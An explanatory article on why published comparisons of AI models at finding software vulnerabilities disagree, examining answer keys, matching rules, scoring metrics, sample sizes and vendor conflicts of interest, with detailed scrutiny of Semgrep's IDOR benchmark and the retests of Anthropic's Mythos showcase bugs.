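# Why security vendors' comparisons of AI models at finding software vulnerabilities disagree

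## How a vulnerability-detection comparison is made and scored

A software vulnerability is a weakness that, when triggered by accident or on purpose, makes a program break its own security rules. For example, a stranger might be able to read a customer's invoice, or a crafted file might make a server run an attacker's commands. Programmers have long searched for vulnerabilities by hand and with static application security testing (SAST) scanners, which examine source code without running it, traditionally by fixed rules. Large language models now do this work too. Security companies, academics, AI developers and governments publish tests of how well each model finds vulnerabilities, but their rankings conflict.

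Two such tests appeared within two days in June 2026. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells a code scanner, ranked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with F1 scores of 39% and 28%. Then *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026), written for the data company Appen, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first of 21 models because it found the most known flaws, 62.4% of 141. Both companies gave the models the source code of web applications to read, but each figure depends on a series of choices the tester made.

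### Finding, reproducing and exploiting

The first thing to check is what task the models had to do. To find a flaw, a model starts from the code, with at most a hint about the type of weakness, and reports where the flaw is. Semgrep and Appen both tested this.

Reproducing a flaw is a narrower task. *CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects. An agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) receives the unpatched source code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Under the prompt in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), the agent can try multiple inputs and learns after each one whether the program crashed.

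Exploiting a flaw means turning an input that triggers it into an attack that achieves something. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives the agent a triggering input at the start of each of its 898 cases. *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) divides the progress from running one buggy line to taking full control of the target into 16 measurable steps. It uses known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 and gives the models the patch. As of May 2026, the public models tested routinely caused a crash but did not reliably break out of V8's sandbox.

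Scores on these tasks are not directly comparable. In August 2026 the leading models scored about 84% on CyberGym in tests by Z.ai, the developer of GLM, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A month earlier, Ubl and Dodds (2026) reported in *DeepsecBench*, a test by the cloud company Vercel, that the best model found 30.7% of the known flaws when it had to search for them. Task names can also be misleading. *BountyBench* (2025) has a task called Detect in which the agent must submit an exploit, so a model that only pointed to the right line would score nothing.

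### From code to findings

A tester begins by choosing code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent years running trials of code scanners, and in *SATE VI Report*, Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) explain why good test code is scarce. It should resemble real software, have flaws whose locations are known, and contain enough of them for statistics. Code that meets any two of these criteria is easy to find. A large production program is realistic and has plenty of flaws, but nobody knows them all. Publicly registered vulnerabilities (CVEs) are real and documented, but any one program has only a few. Synthetic code can supply many labeled flaws, but it is much simpler than what programmers write. The NIST team tried planting bugs in real programs, but the scanners found the planted bugs at a different rate from the natural ones.

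Language models are also hard to test because they may have seen the test code and its published flaws during training. Vercel keeps its repository secret for this reason. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a research paper on missing permission checks in web applications, includes only flaws with public advisories from 2025 or later, but this cutoff helps less with each new generation of models.

The tester next needs an answer key, the list of flaws it treats as really present. Testers often call this "ground truth", which NIST defines as knowledge of all the weaknesses in the test code. Nobody has that knowledge except for synthetic code, so in practice the key is whatever list of flaws someone has compiled. *ABSENTIA* uses 30 public advisories, each of which a security researcher checked against the fix. Appen had two experts annotate each application and a third adjudicate. The scanner company Snyk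 used the 44 findings of its own product in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026).

The model also needs a harness, the software that feeds it code, gives it tools, sets its budget and collects its findings. At one extreme is a bare prompt with the code, instructions and basic file tools. At the other, the harness lists every address at which a web application accepts requests and sends the model to them one at a time. Even with the harness fixed, the tester decides how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. In Vercel's test, GPT-5.6 Sol found 71 of 231 flaws at a very high reasoning setting, for $55.98, and 49 at the medium setting, for $17.95. These two results rank first and fifth in the same table.

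The tester then has to decide how many times to run the test. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), running the same agent on one application three times with the same prompt produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. Vercel publishes the median of three runs. *ABSENTIA* gives three accurate summaries of the same 40 runs, five on each of eight applications. Recall, the share of known flaws found, was 0.68 for an average single run, 0.75 if only one of the five runs had to find a flaw, and 0.50 if all five had to find it.

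The models report flaws in prose, with file names and line numbers that may be slightly off. A matching rule determines which reports count as items in the key. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) requires the same file, a line within 10 of the marked passage, and an acceptable entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of flaw. *VulnGym* (2026) sets the limit at 5 lines, and for detection applies it at both the start and the end of the flawed path through the code, so a report 8 lines off can pass in *RealVuln* but fail in *VulnGym*. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) matches location by file alone. In *ABSENTIA*, a location filter removes most findings, and a language model then judges whether each remaining one describes the flaw in the key. A human checker agreed with the model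 in 81 of 85 cases.

### From findings to a score

A finding that matches an item in the key is a true positive (TP). A finding that the tester counts as wrong is a false positive (FP), and an item in the key that the model missed is a false negative (FN). The three formulas below use these counts.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported findings that count as real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the flaws in the key that the model found.
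- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. If code contains ten flaws and a model correctly reports one and nothing else, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Findings that are not in the answer key are hard to score because they may be false or may be real flaws that the key's makers missed. Appen's *Leaderboard v3* counts them all as false positives, although Sinanan-Singh acknowledges that some may be real. Vercel has a second model judge them. In the Node.js study, about a quarter of the findings had no match, which the paper attributes to both over-reporting and gaps in the key. Precision becomes meaningless when a test rules out false positives. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026)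 tested models only on vulnerable functions, so precision was 1.0 by construction.

A complete tally would include true negatives, the safe places that the model correctly left unflagged. Nobody can count them in a real codebase, because it is unclear what one "place" would be (a line, a function, a web address) and nobody knows which places are free of undiscovered flaws. Without true negatives, one cannot calculate the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of safe places that a model wrongly flags.

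Testers have partial substitutes. *ABSENTIA* uses 240 vulnerable cases and 437 safe ones from OWASP's synthetic Python suite, though Delaitre and colleagues warn that safe code outnumbers flawed code far more heavily in production, so the rates may not be the same there. Pellew and Raza mark 120 traps, which are passages that look dangerous but are not. Testers can also use patched pairs, which contain the same code before and after a fix. A model gets credit only if it reports the flaw in the old version and reports nothing in the new one.

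Comparisons can also use the same term for different measures. "True positive rate" normally means recall, and OWASP, a web-security foundation, uses it that way, but Semgrep's 2025 report uses it for precision. In that report, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported 59 insecure direct object references (IDORs), which are missing checks that let one user reach another's data by changing an identifier. Thirteen were real, and Semgrep gave this as a true positive rate of 22%. Semgrep could not calculate recall because it could not measure what the agent had missed in real applications.

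An invented example shows how much the scoring rules can affect a model's score. The answer key lists 10 flaws, and the model reports 12 findings. Five match fully. Two correctly identify the type of two other flaws in the key but give the wrong location. Two are duplicates of matched findings, one is a real flaw missing from the key, and two are entirely wrong. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

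| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: only full matches count, everything else is false | 5/12 | 5/10 | 0.45 |
| Merge the duplicates | 5/10 | 5/10 | 0.50 |
| Accept a match on type alone | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| Add the new flaw to the key | 8/10 | 8/11 | 0.76 |

The first and last rows score the same model output, and neither score is the correct one. A finding that matches the answer key only on type may be the right flaw with a neighbouring file cited, or a different claim that happens to share the type. Merging duplicates makes sense for someone who wants to know what the model noticed, but less so for the developer who has to read all 12 reports. Adding a flaw to the answer key affects every model's score, so a rival that found 5 of the original 10 now has 5 of 11.

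The last choice is which score to rank by. Testers who think a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm often replace F1 with F2 = 5PR / (4P + R) or F3 = 10PR / (9P + R), which give recall more weight than precision. (Ubl and Dodds describe F2 as weighting recall twice as much as precision, and Pellew and Raza as four times, but the formula is the same.) The choice can change which tool ranks higher. In *RealVuln*, the commercial scanner Kolega.Dev beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 73.0 to 51.7 on F3 but loses by 52.4 to 60.9 on F1, with the same findings. Pellew and Raza, who disclose that they work for Kolega.Dev, made F3 the headline measure. Delaitre and colleagues prefer to keep precision and recall separate, because two quite different tools can have the same F1.

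### How much a few flaws can tell

Ten flaws is a small sample, so a model that found 5 might have found 3 or 7 of ten others of the same kind. A confidence interval puts a range around the score to allow for that luck. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Position* that, at the 95% level, the method produces ranges that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. They find that the usual formula gives ranges that are too narrow on small tests, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 5 flaws out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. For 264 out of 300, an example in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it runs only from 83.8% to 91.2%.

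Some published scores are based on few flaws. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) examines one repository with 27 flaws, of which the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found seven (26%) over five scans and Claude Opus 4.8 found four (15%). The Wilson intervals are 13% to 45% and 6% to 32%. Because both models faced the same flaws, a flaw-by-flaw comparison could separate them better than the two overlapping intervals do, but a lead of three flaws is small. The intervals also account only for chance in which flaws the test included. They don't account for a faulty answer key or a generous matching rule, either of which can shift a score by more than the interval's whole width.

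### Who runs the tests

Many comparisons come from companies that sell scanners, such as Semgrep, Snyk and Kolega.Dev. These companies benefit when their product outperforms a model used on its own, and Semgrep's product comes first in the company's *3.5x more true positives* (2026). A good result for a cheap open-weight model also benefits a vendor whose product can run on several models. Pellew and Raza call this a structural conflict of interest, since each vendor selects the conditions and interprets the results, and they acknowledge having the same conflict. Their remedy is to publish the answer key, the raw findings and the scoring code. Appen and Vercel withhold their answer keys, which prevents models from training on the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

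Appen supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, so it benefits when the best model misses nearly four in ten of the flaws that human experts identified. Its post invites developers to submit models for scoring. Vercel sells access to many models through one gateway, and its report recommends using several. AI developers want high scores for their own models and choose which benchmarks and budgets to report. When Anthropic presented Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, it reported a CyberGym score of 28.9% under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per vulnerability and added that real attackers rarely face such a limit.

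Researchers usually have no scanner to sell, but for a paper they need a benchmark that existing systems find hard or a method that beats those systems. *ABSENTIA* introduces both a tool and the benchmark on which that tool comes first. Government testers have nothing to sell, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works for a government that competes with China over AI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6. NIST's older scanner trials did not rank tools, and Delaitre and colleagues told readers not to use the results to rate or choose them.

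## Semgrep's benchmark: the same models under different harnesses and matching rules

Semgrep has tested language models on IDORs since 2025. It describes the 2026 benchmark as the same each time, but the same model can score very differently from one post to the next. GLM 5.2's F1 fell from 39% in June 2026 to 26.8% in August, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 65.6% to 51.0% in eleven days. Several posts also test Semgrep Multimodal, the harness the company sells, which usually scores well above the models used on their own.

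### The 2025 trial

In September 2025 Semgrep ran two coding agents on 11 open-source Python web applications totalling more than 800,000 lines of code. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, all long since superseded. In each prompt, Semgrep posed as a core developer who had heard that the code contained several flaws of a given type and wanted the agent to find them all. Telling the agents that the flaws existed may have encouraged doubtful reports. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them against running software. They judged 46 of Claude Code's findings real (14%) and 21 of Codex's (18%).

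The results behind these averages were uneven. Claude Code found ten of its 13 real IDORs in a single application, where all its reports were correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 reports were correct. In that first application, three identical runs produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings. Claude Code's 22% precision on IDORs therefore depended heavily on one application, and probably on which run Semgrep counted.

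Semgrep attributes the variation between runs to how agents handle large codebases. An agent cannot keep everything it has read in context, so it summarises as it goes and loses details such as function names and file paths, which differ from run to run. Many tracking systems assume that a flaw has been fixed once it stops appearing in scans, so a flaw that one run misses may be wrongly marked as fixed.

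### One type of flaw in four codebases

The 2026 benchmark has an answer key, which the 2025 trial lacked, so it can measure recall as well as precision. *Operationalizing AI-Powered Detection* (Semgrep, May 2026) described the benchmark as "90+" vulnerabilities in four widely used open-source repositories. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (Semgrep, 2026) reported that the set had 275 human-reviewed labels by late August. Of these, 144 marked real IDORs and 131 marked code that reviewers had judged not to be an IDOR.

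IDORs are hard to find because the flaw is a check that is missing or covers the wrong thing, so there is no dangerous function to search for. Suppose a user asks an application to delete comment 57 from project 12. The application checks that the user may edit project 12, then deletes comment 57 without checking that it belongs to that project. By changing the comment number, the user can delete comments from other people's projects. Someone reading the code could see the permission check and easily conclude that the code is safe.

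Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (July 2026) explains why the company tests for only one type of flaw, IDOR. When a model without a special harness looks for every kind of vulnerability at once, its results vary so much between runs that it is difficult to draw statistical conclusions. Semgrep acknowledges that IDOR results may not carry over to other flaws, and it already has some evidence of this. On 17 July, it reported that over repeated scans of one repository, GLM 5.2 found 22% of the known IDORs but only 5.6% of the server-side request forgeries (flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf).

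In the basic version of the test, the model gets a copy of the repository and a prompt that explains what an IDOR is, what to look for, what to skip, how to investigate and how to report. Pydantic AI, a small general-purpose agent library, lets it open files and move around the code. Semgrep calls this a "guided prompt", but it is still a bare prompt in the sense used here, because no software tells the model where to look.

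Semgrep Multimodal does tell it. The harness rests on a claim about what models are bad at. Semgrep says they judge a given endpoint (an address at which the application accepts requests) very well but, when left to explore, fail to notice up to 90% of endpoints. The harness therefore divides the work:

1. Conventional program analysis lists the endpoints and other security-relevant places in the code. This step gives the same list every time.
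2. For each place, the harness assembles a slice of the program containing the relevant functions, the calls between them and the path that user-supplied data takes.
3. The model receives these slices one at a time and decides whether each contains an exploitable flaw.
4. The harness removes duplicates and filters out findings that look unreliable.

The model does the same kind of reasoning in both versions, but in Semgrep Multimodal it doesn't choose what to read.

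### What the posts print for the same models

The table gives the F1 scores from five 2026 posts. A dash means the post has no score for that combination. "Fixed rules" means software matched findings to the answer key by set criteria, and "model judge" means a language model decided which findings matched.

| Model and harness | 12 June | 22 June | 22 July | 14 August | 25 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
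| GLM 5.2, bare prompt | – | 39% | 34.5% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| GLM 5.3, bare prompt | – | – | – | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, bare prompt | 21.4% | – | 34.3% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | – | 28% (row shared with Opus 4.7) | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Security | 20.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.8, Semgrep Multimodal | 53.5% | 53% | 44.8% | – | – |
| Opus 5, bare prompt | – | – | – | 65.6% | 51.0% |
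| GPT-5.6 Luna, bare prompt | – | – | 31.4% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Mythos, Claude Security | – | – | – | – | 23.7% |
| Scorer | Not stated | Not stated | Fixed rules | Fixed rules for the rows repeated on 25 August | Fixed rules, but a model judge for Mythos |

Claude Security is Anthropic's own scanning product, Mythos is an Anthropic model that had been available to only a few companies, and GPT-5.6 Luna is the cheapest of three OpenAI models released together. The last two columns mostly contain the same measurements. Nine of the eleven rows in Semgrep's 14 August post, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), reappear unchanged on 25 August. The other two, Opus 5 and GLM 5.3, have new, lower numbers.

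Semgrep explains some of the differences in its post of 12 June. It says it had improved the guided prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall. This cut its own product's advantage from seven or eight times the bare model's recall to 3.5 times. Semgrep deserves credit for publishing this, since the weaker prompt made its product look better. The change also shows how much of a vendor's advantage can come from the baseline it picks.

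The 28% for Opus 4.8 on 22 June comes from a different harness. In that test, Semgrep ran Anthropic's models through Claude Code and the open-weight models through Pydantic AI, with the same IDOR prompt. Semgrep warns in the post that this is not a like-for-like comparison of raw models, but still concludes that GLM 5.2 beat Claude Code among models with "the same minimal prompt and harness". The record-keeping was loose in other ways too. The text gives Claude Code an F1 of 32%, but the table has 37% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 28% for the row shared by Opus 4.8 and 4.7, so 32% may be an average of the two. For GPT-5.5, the harness column has a note that a colleague assumes it was Codex but does not know.

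Semgrep does not explain why GLM 5.2 fell from 39% to 26.8%. It says the June figure came from one run, so chance could account for much of the drop. In August Semgrep noticed that GLM 5.3 had scored below its predecessor. It called IDOR detection noisy on any model and promised to run both GLM models again several times. On 25 August it added that the choice of matching rule "moved ours enough that we're re-running". It did not say which scores had moved or in which direction, or mention that Opus 5 had scored 65.6% eleven days earlier. Semgrep had not published the promised results by the end of September, judging by the six posts from that month in Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026).

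Between July and August, GLM 5.2 lost about 8 points and Opus 4.8 about 11, while GPT-5.6 Luna gained almost 17. A single change to the benchmark would not explain this pattern, because a bigger answer key or a stricter matching rule would normally push all three scores in the same direction. Run-to-run variation or different reasoning settings could have moved them apart. The number of runs also varied. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) says its 13 July results are based on ten runs.

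GLM 5.2's July F1 score is printed as 34.5%, but its printed precision of 86.3% and recall of 23.8% give 37.3%. Semgrep may have averaged F1 scores from separate repositories or runs, which gives a different result from calculating F1 from average precision and recall. The higher score would put GLM 5.2 three points ahead of Opus 4.8 instead of tied with it.

GLM 5.2 scores higher than Opus 4.8 in every post that covers both, but its lead was 11 points in June, 0.2 in July and 3.2 in August. The August lead probably amounts to a difference of two flaws, as the next calculation shows.

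### Did GLM 5.2 find more than Mythos?

In its post of 25 August, Semgrep tried to quantify "Mythos-class", a phrase vendors had begun to use for any very capable security model. Semgrep reported that Mythos had 80.0% precision and 13.9% recall, ranking 15th of 17 configurations for recall. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run, had 82.6% precision and 16.0% recall, and Semgrep concluded that it was "more accurate and more thorough" than Mythos.

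Semgrep tested the two models differently. It ran GLM 5.2 with a bare prompt that told the model to look for IDORs and how to find them. For this comparison, Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Claude Security, which looks for many types of flaw. A month earlier, Semgrep had said it tested one type at a time because such broad searches vary wildly. It scored GLM 5.2 with fixed rules and Mythos with a model judge that compared the meaning of findings. Semgrep lists the differences in harness, search scope and scoring as caveats but still ranks the models together.

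There also seems to be a difference that the caveats don't mention. Semgrep says that Mythos found 20 of 144 real IDORs, or 13.9%. It gives no count for GLM 5.2, but a run cost $4.29 and each true positive cost $0.23, so the model must have found about 19 (4.29 / 0.23 = 18.7, and 19 is the only whole number consistent with the rounded costs). That is 13.2% of 144 or 16.0% of 119.

The same division works for other models. The costs per run come from the 25 August post, and the costs per true positive come from the 14 August post.

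| Model | Cost per run | Cost per true positive | Implied number found | Printed recall | Implied size of answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $4.29 | $0.23 | 19 | 16.0% | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17.61 | $1.04 | 17 | 14.3% | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $18.60 | $0.66 | 28 | 23.5% | 119 |
| Grok 4.6 | $4.84 | $0.21 | 23 | 20.0% | 115 |
| Mythos | – | – | 20 (stated) | 13.9% | 144 (stated) |

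These counts match the printed precision figures of 82.6% for GLM 5.2 (19 correct findings out of 23) and 68.0% for Opus 4.8 (17 out of 25). The 12 June scores fit the same pattern, with 15 of 119 for Opus 4.8 on the bare prompt.

These counts are inferred from rounded figures, and Semgrep has not confirmed them. The printed scores could be averages over several runs, in which case whole-number counts would mean little, though so many rows would be unlikely to fit by accident. If the counts are right, the answer key may have had 119 flaws for one model and 144 for another because reviewers added 25 over the summer without rescoring the older runs. Alternatively, the fixed rules may not have been able to use some labels, or some runs may have skipped part of the code. Skipped code could also affect the scores at the top of the table. Opus 5's two scores don't fit 119 as single runs, but they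 do fit 20 and then 13 flaws out of 34. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three OpenAI models, fits 21 out of 85. Since 34 and 85 add up to 119, each model may have run on only some of the four repositories, but this is a guess.

Mythos found 20 flaws and GLM 5.2 found 19, but GLM 5.2 has the higher recall only because Semgrep divided its count by a smaller number. Dividing both counts by 144 would not correct this, because GLM 5.2 may have found some of the other 25 flaws without getting credit for them. Its lead in precision is just as small, with 4 of its 23 findings wrong, against what must be 5 of 25 for Mythos.

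Even without these problems, the samples are too small to separate GLM 5.2 from Mythos. The 95% Wilson interval is about 9% to 20% for Mythos, which found 20 of 144 flaws, and about 10% to 24% for GLM 5.2, which found 19 of 119. These ranges mostly overlap, and they don't include the variation between runs. The same post gives a sense of that variation in its results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Semgrep ran it through two hosting services and got recalls of 24.4% and 21.8%. That 2.6-point gap, for one model, is larger than the 2.1 points by which GLM 5.2 supposedly beat Mythos.

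Some models found clearly more IDORs than Mythos did. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the three, had a recall of 29.4%. If that is 35 out of 119, its interval runs from about 22% to 38%, above the whole range for Mythos. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which flaws the test included, but the harness, the breadth of the search or the scorer could still explain it.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Mythos in the same harness, Claude Security, though Semgrep does not make it. Semgrep ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Security on 12 June and got a precision of 63.6% and a recall of 12.2%. Mythos, run later, had 80.0% and 13.9%. Mythos was therefore more precise and had similar recall, although the scoring may have changed between the runs. Semgrep (2026) reported on 27 August that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanning product, had a recall of 11.3%, so all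 three runs of AI developers' own scanners had a recall between 11% and 14%. Perhaps a product that looks for every kind of vulnerability finds roughly that share of these IDORs whichever strong model it uses. If so, Mythos's recall depended more on how Claude Security searches than on the model itself.

Semgrep has had better results with Mythos in another setting. According to Plushcap's summary of a talk at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Semgrep's chief technology officer said researchers with early access to the model had combined it with program analysis and dynamic testing. They reported 100 vulnerabilities in major open-source projects and confirmed each one on running software. There was no answer key and no other model to compare with, so these results don't measure recall, but they suggest that 20 out of 144 is not the limit of what Mythos can find.

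### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Semgrep has concluded in nearly every post that the harness matters more than the model. It made this claim most strongly on 25 August, when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, more than the gap between any two models. Recall across the raw models varied 5.7-fold, from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 38.2% for Opus 5.

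The claim is arithmetically true, but only narrowly, and it depends on the starting point. Sol's recall on the bare prompt was 24.7%. The highest figure in the post is 72.2% with a harness, apparently for Sol in Semgrep Multimodal. A 6.5-fold range would put the lowest near 11%, close to the 11.3% that Semgrep published for Codex Security two days later. On this reading, Semgrep's harness multiplied the bare model's recall by 2.9, while Codex Security cut it by more than half. For someone who has a bare model and is deciding whether to add a harness or change models, the relevant figure is the 2.9-fold gain, which is well below the 5.7-fold spread between models.

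The spread between models also depends on which ones are compared. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.17 a run, while Opus 5 cost $22.23 and may have run on only part of the code. Without those two, recall ranges from 11.7% to 34.5%, a factor of 2.9, which is the same as the gain from the harness. So whether the model or the harness appears to matter more depends on which models and products are included.

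Better evidence comes from the post of 22 July, in which Semgrep ran six models both ways and scored them all by fixed rules.

| Model | Recall, bare prompt | Recall, Semgrep Multimodal | Increase | Precision, bare prompt | Precision, Semgrep Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 65% | 3.4-fold | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% | 63% | 3.2-fold | 87% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 73% | 2.9-fold | 88% | 53% |
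| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 36% | 2.6-fold | 84% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 32% | 1.5-fold | 91% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.6% | 30.1% | 1.3-fold | 68.4% | 59.5% |

Every model found more vulnerabilities with the harness on this benchmark, but the gain was more than twice as large for Luna as for Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3. The harness also widened the differences between models, from 1.8-fold on the bare prompt to 2.4-fold inside Semgrep Multimodal. A customer using the product with Opus 4.8 would have gained more recall by switching to Sol (32% to 73%) than Opus 4.8 had gained from the product over the bare prompt (21% to 32%). It seems wrong to describe the harness and the model as separate contributions when the size of each depends so much on the other.

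As recall rose, precision fell for all six models. With Sol, nearly half of the reported findings were wrong, compared with about one in eight on the bare prompt. Sol's F1 still rose from 38.9% to 61.7%, but a team with little time to check reports might reasonably prefer the bare prompt's shorter list.

The size of the advantage has also varied widely between posts. In 2025 Semgrep reported 90% better recall than Claude Code alone. In May 2026 it reported 8.2 times as many true positives as Opus 4.6 on its own. With Opus 4.8 the factor was 3.5 in June and 1.5 in July. The better prompt explains the drop from May to June. From June to July, the bare model's recall rose from 12.6% to 21% and the harnessed model's fell from 43.5% to 32%. Semgrep doesn't explain either change.

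Claude Security's results in June weigh against a general rule that harnesses help. It is also a harness, but it did not improve Opus 4.8's recall, which was 12.2% with it and 12.6% with the bare prompt. It also cost $72.55 for each true positive, compared with $0.77 for the bare prompt. Semgrep cites this as proof that scaffolding can be inefficient. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, though, if Claude Security was looking for many types of flaw in June, as it was in August, because Semgrep then attributed the cost of the whole search to the IDORs alone.

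The other result comes from the hardest of the four repositories, which Semgrep scanned five times with each model in July. Together, five models found 8 of the 27 known IDORs. Semgrep says its harness works because models reason well but look in too few places. If so, a harness that visits every endpoint should recover most of the 19 IDORs the models missed, but Semgrep's recovered two. In a single scan it found 21% of the IDORs on average, against 14% to 16% for the bare models. (It was running the older Opus 4.6, so a newer model might have done better.) When Semgrep's researchers read the missed code, they found that about half of the cases depended on checks spread over several functions. In the rest, the models had caught a missing check in the code for downloading files, a textbook example, but overlooked the same mistake in the code for documents and prompts. Listing endpoints doesn't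 solve either problem if the model misjudges the code it finds there.

The model can also make up much of the difference by itself. On 14 August, Opus 5 scored an F1 of 65.6% with a bare prompt, higher than any F1 these posts give for Semgrep Multimodal with any model. On 25 August it scored 51.0%, below several of the Semgrep Multimodal scores. Whether the best bare model beats Semgrep's product therefore depends on which run is used.

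In June, Semgrep had quoted a more balanced view from Clint Gibler, who had just left the company to lead OpenAI's cybersecurity work. In *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, an issue of his newsletter tl;dr sec, Gibler wrote that AI labs try to convince people that the model is all they need, while security vendors argue that it is all the scaffolding. He thinks the model, prompt, scaffolding and budget all matter, and that improving any of them improves the result. The July table fits his view better than it fits the labs' or the vendors'.

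Semgrep has examined spending the least of Gibler's four factors. It publishes the cost of each run, but it compares one run of a cheap model with one run of an expensive one. Four runs of GLM 5.2 at the August price cost $17.16, slightly less than one run of Opus 4.8. On the hardest repository, Semgrep found that each model caught about 14% of the IDORs in an average scan. Over five scans, Opus 4.8 kept finding the same flaws and reached only 15%, while GLM 5.2 found different ones and reached 22%. GLM 5.2 might therefore find noticeably more than Opus 4.8 on that code for the same money. It might also produce more false alarms, since each new scan can add some. Semgrep did not score precision in that test.

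## The Mythos showcase bugs: searching a whole codebase or reading one marked function

Mythos came 15th of 17 for recall on Semgrep's IDOR benchmark, but it is known for finding a different kind of flaw, in old and heavily reviewed operating-system code. Anthropic published several examples on 7 April 2026. Within ten days, two companies had tested other models on the same two flaws. AISLE reported that small, cheap models could find much of what Mythos had found, while Semgrep reported that even flagship models could not. Most of the disagreement comes from how much of the search the tester had done before the model started.

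### What Anthropic reported

The retests concentrate on two flaws described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). One is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's network file server, which copies data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. This is one of the best-known mistakes in C. The other is a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD tracks the data another computer has received. Carlini and colleagues call this one "quite subtle". To see it, a reader has to combine several conditions that look harmless or impossible on their own, one of which arises only when large numbers wrap around.

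Anthropic's simple harness put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, then started Claude Code with Mythos Preview and a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model could run the program to test suspected bugs. It also narrowed the search itself by ranking every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Each agent then focused on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. A final Mythos agent reviewed the reports and dropped the minor ones.

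About a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Anthropic sells the model and cited these abilities when it restricted access. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so it kept their details secret. Outsiders could retest only the few flaws Anthropic had chosen to show.

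### One function, with hints

AISLE sells a system that finds and patches vulnerabilities and can run on models from several developers. The company's founder, Stanislav Fort, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this work lies in the system and not the model.

Fort cut the flawed function out of the FreeBSD kernel and sent it to each of eight models in a single request, without tools. Fort told them in the prompt that the function handled credentials from the network and that a particular length came from the incoming packet. All eight reported the overflow, including a model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The overflow occurs because the code uses that length without properly checking it, so the prompt had almost identified the flaw already.

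*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the OpenBSD prompt also revealed the least obvious step in the argument by telling the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the whole chain. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

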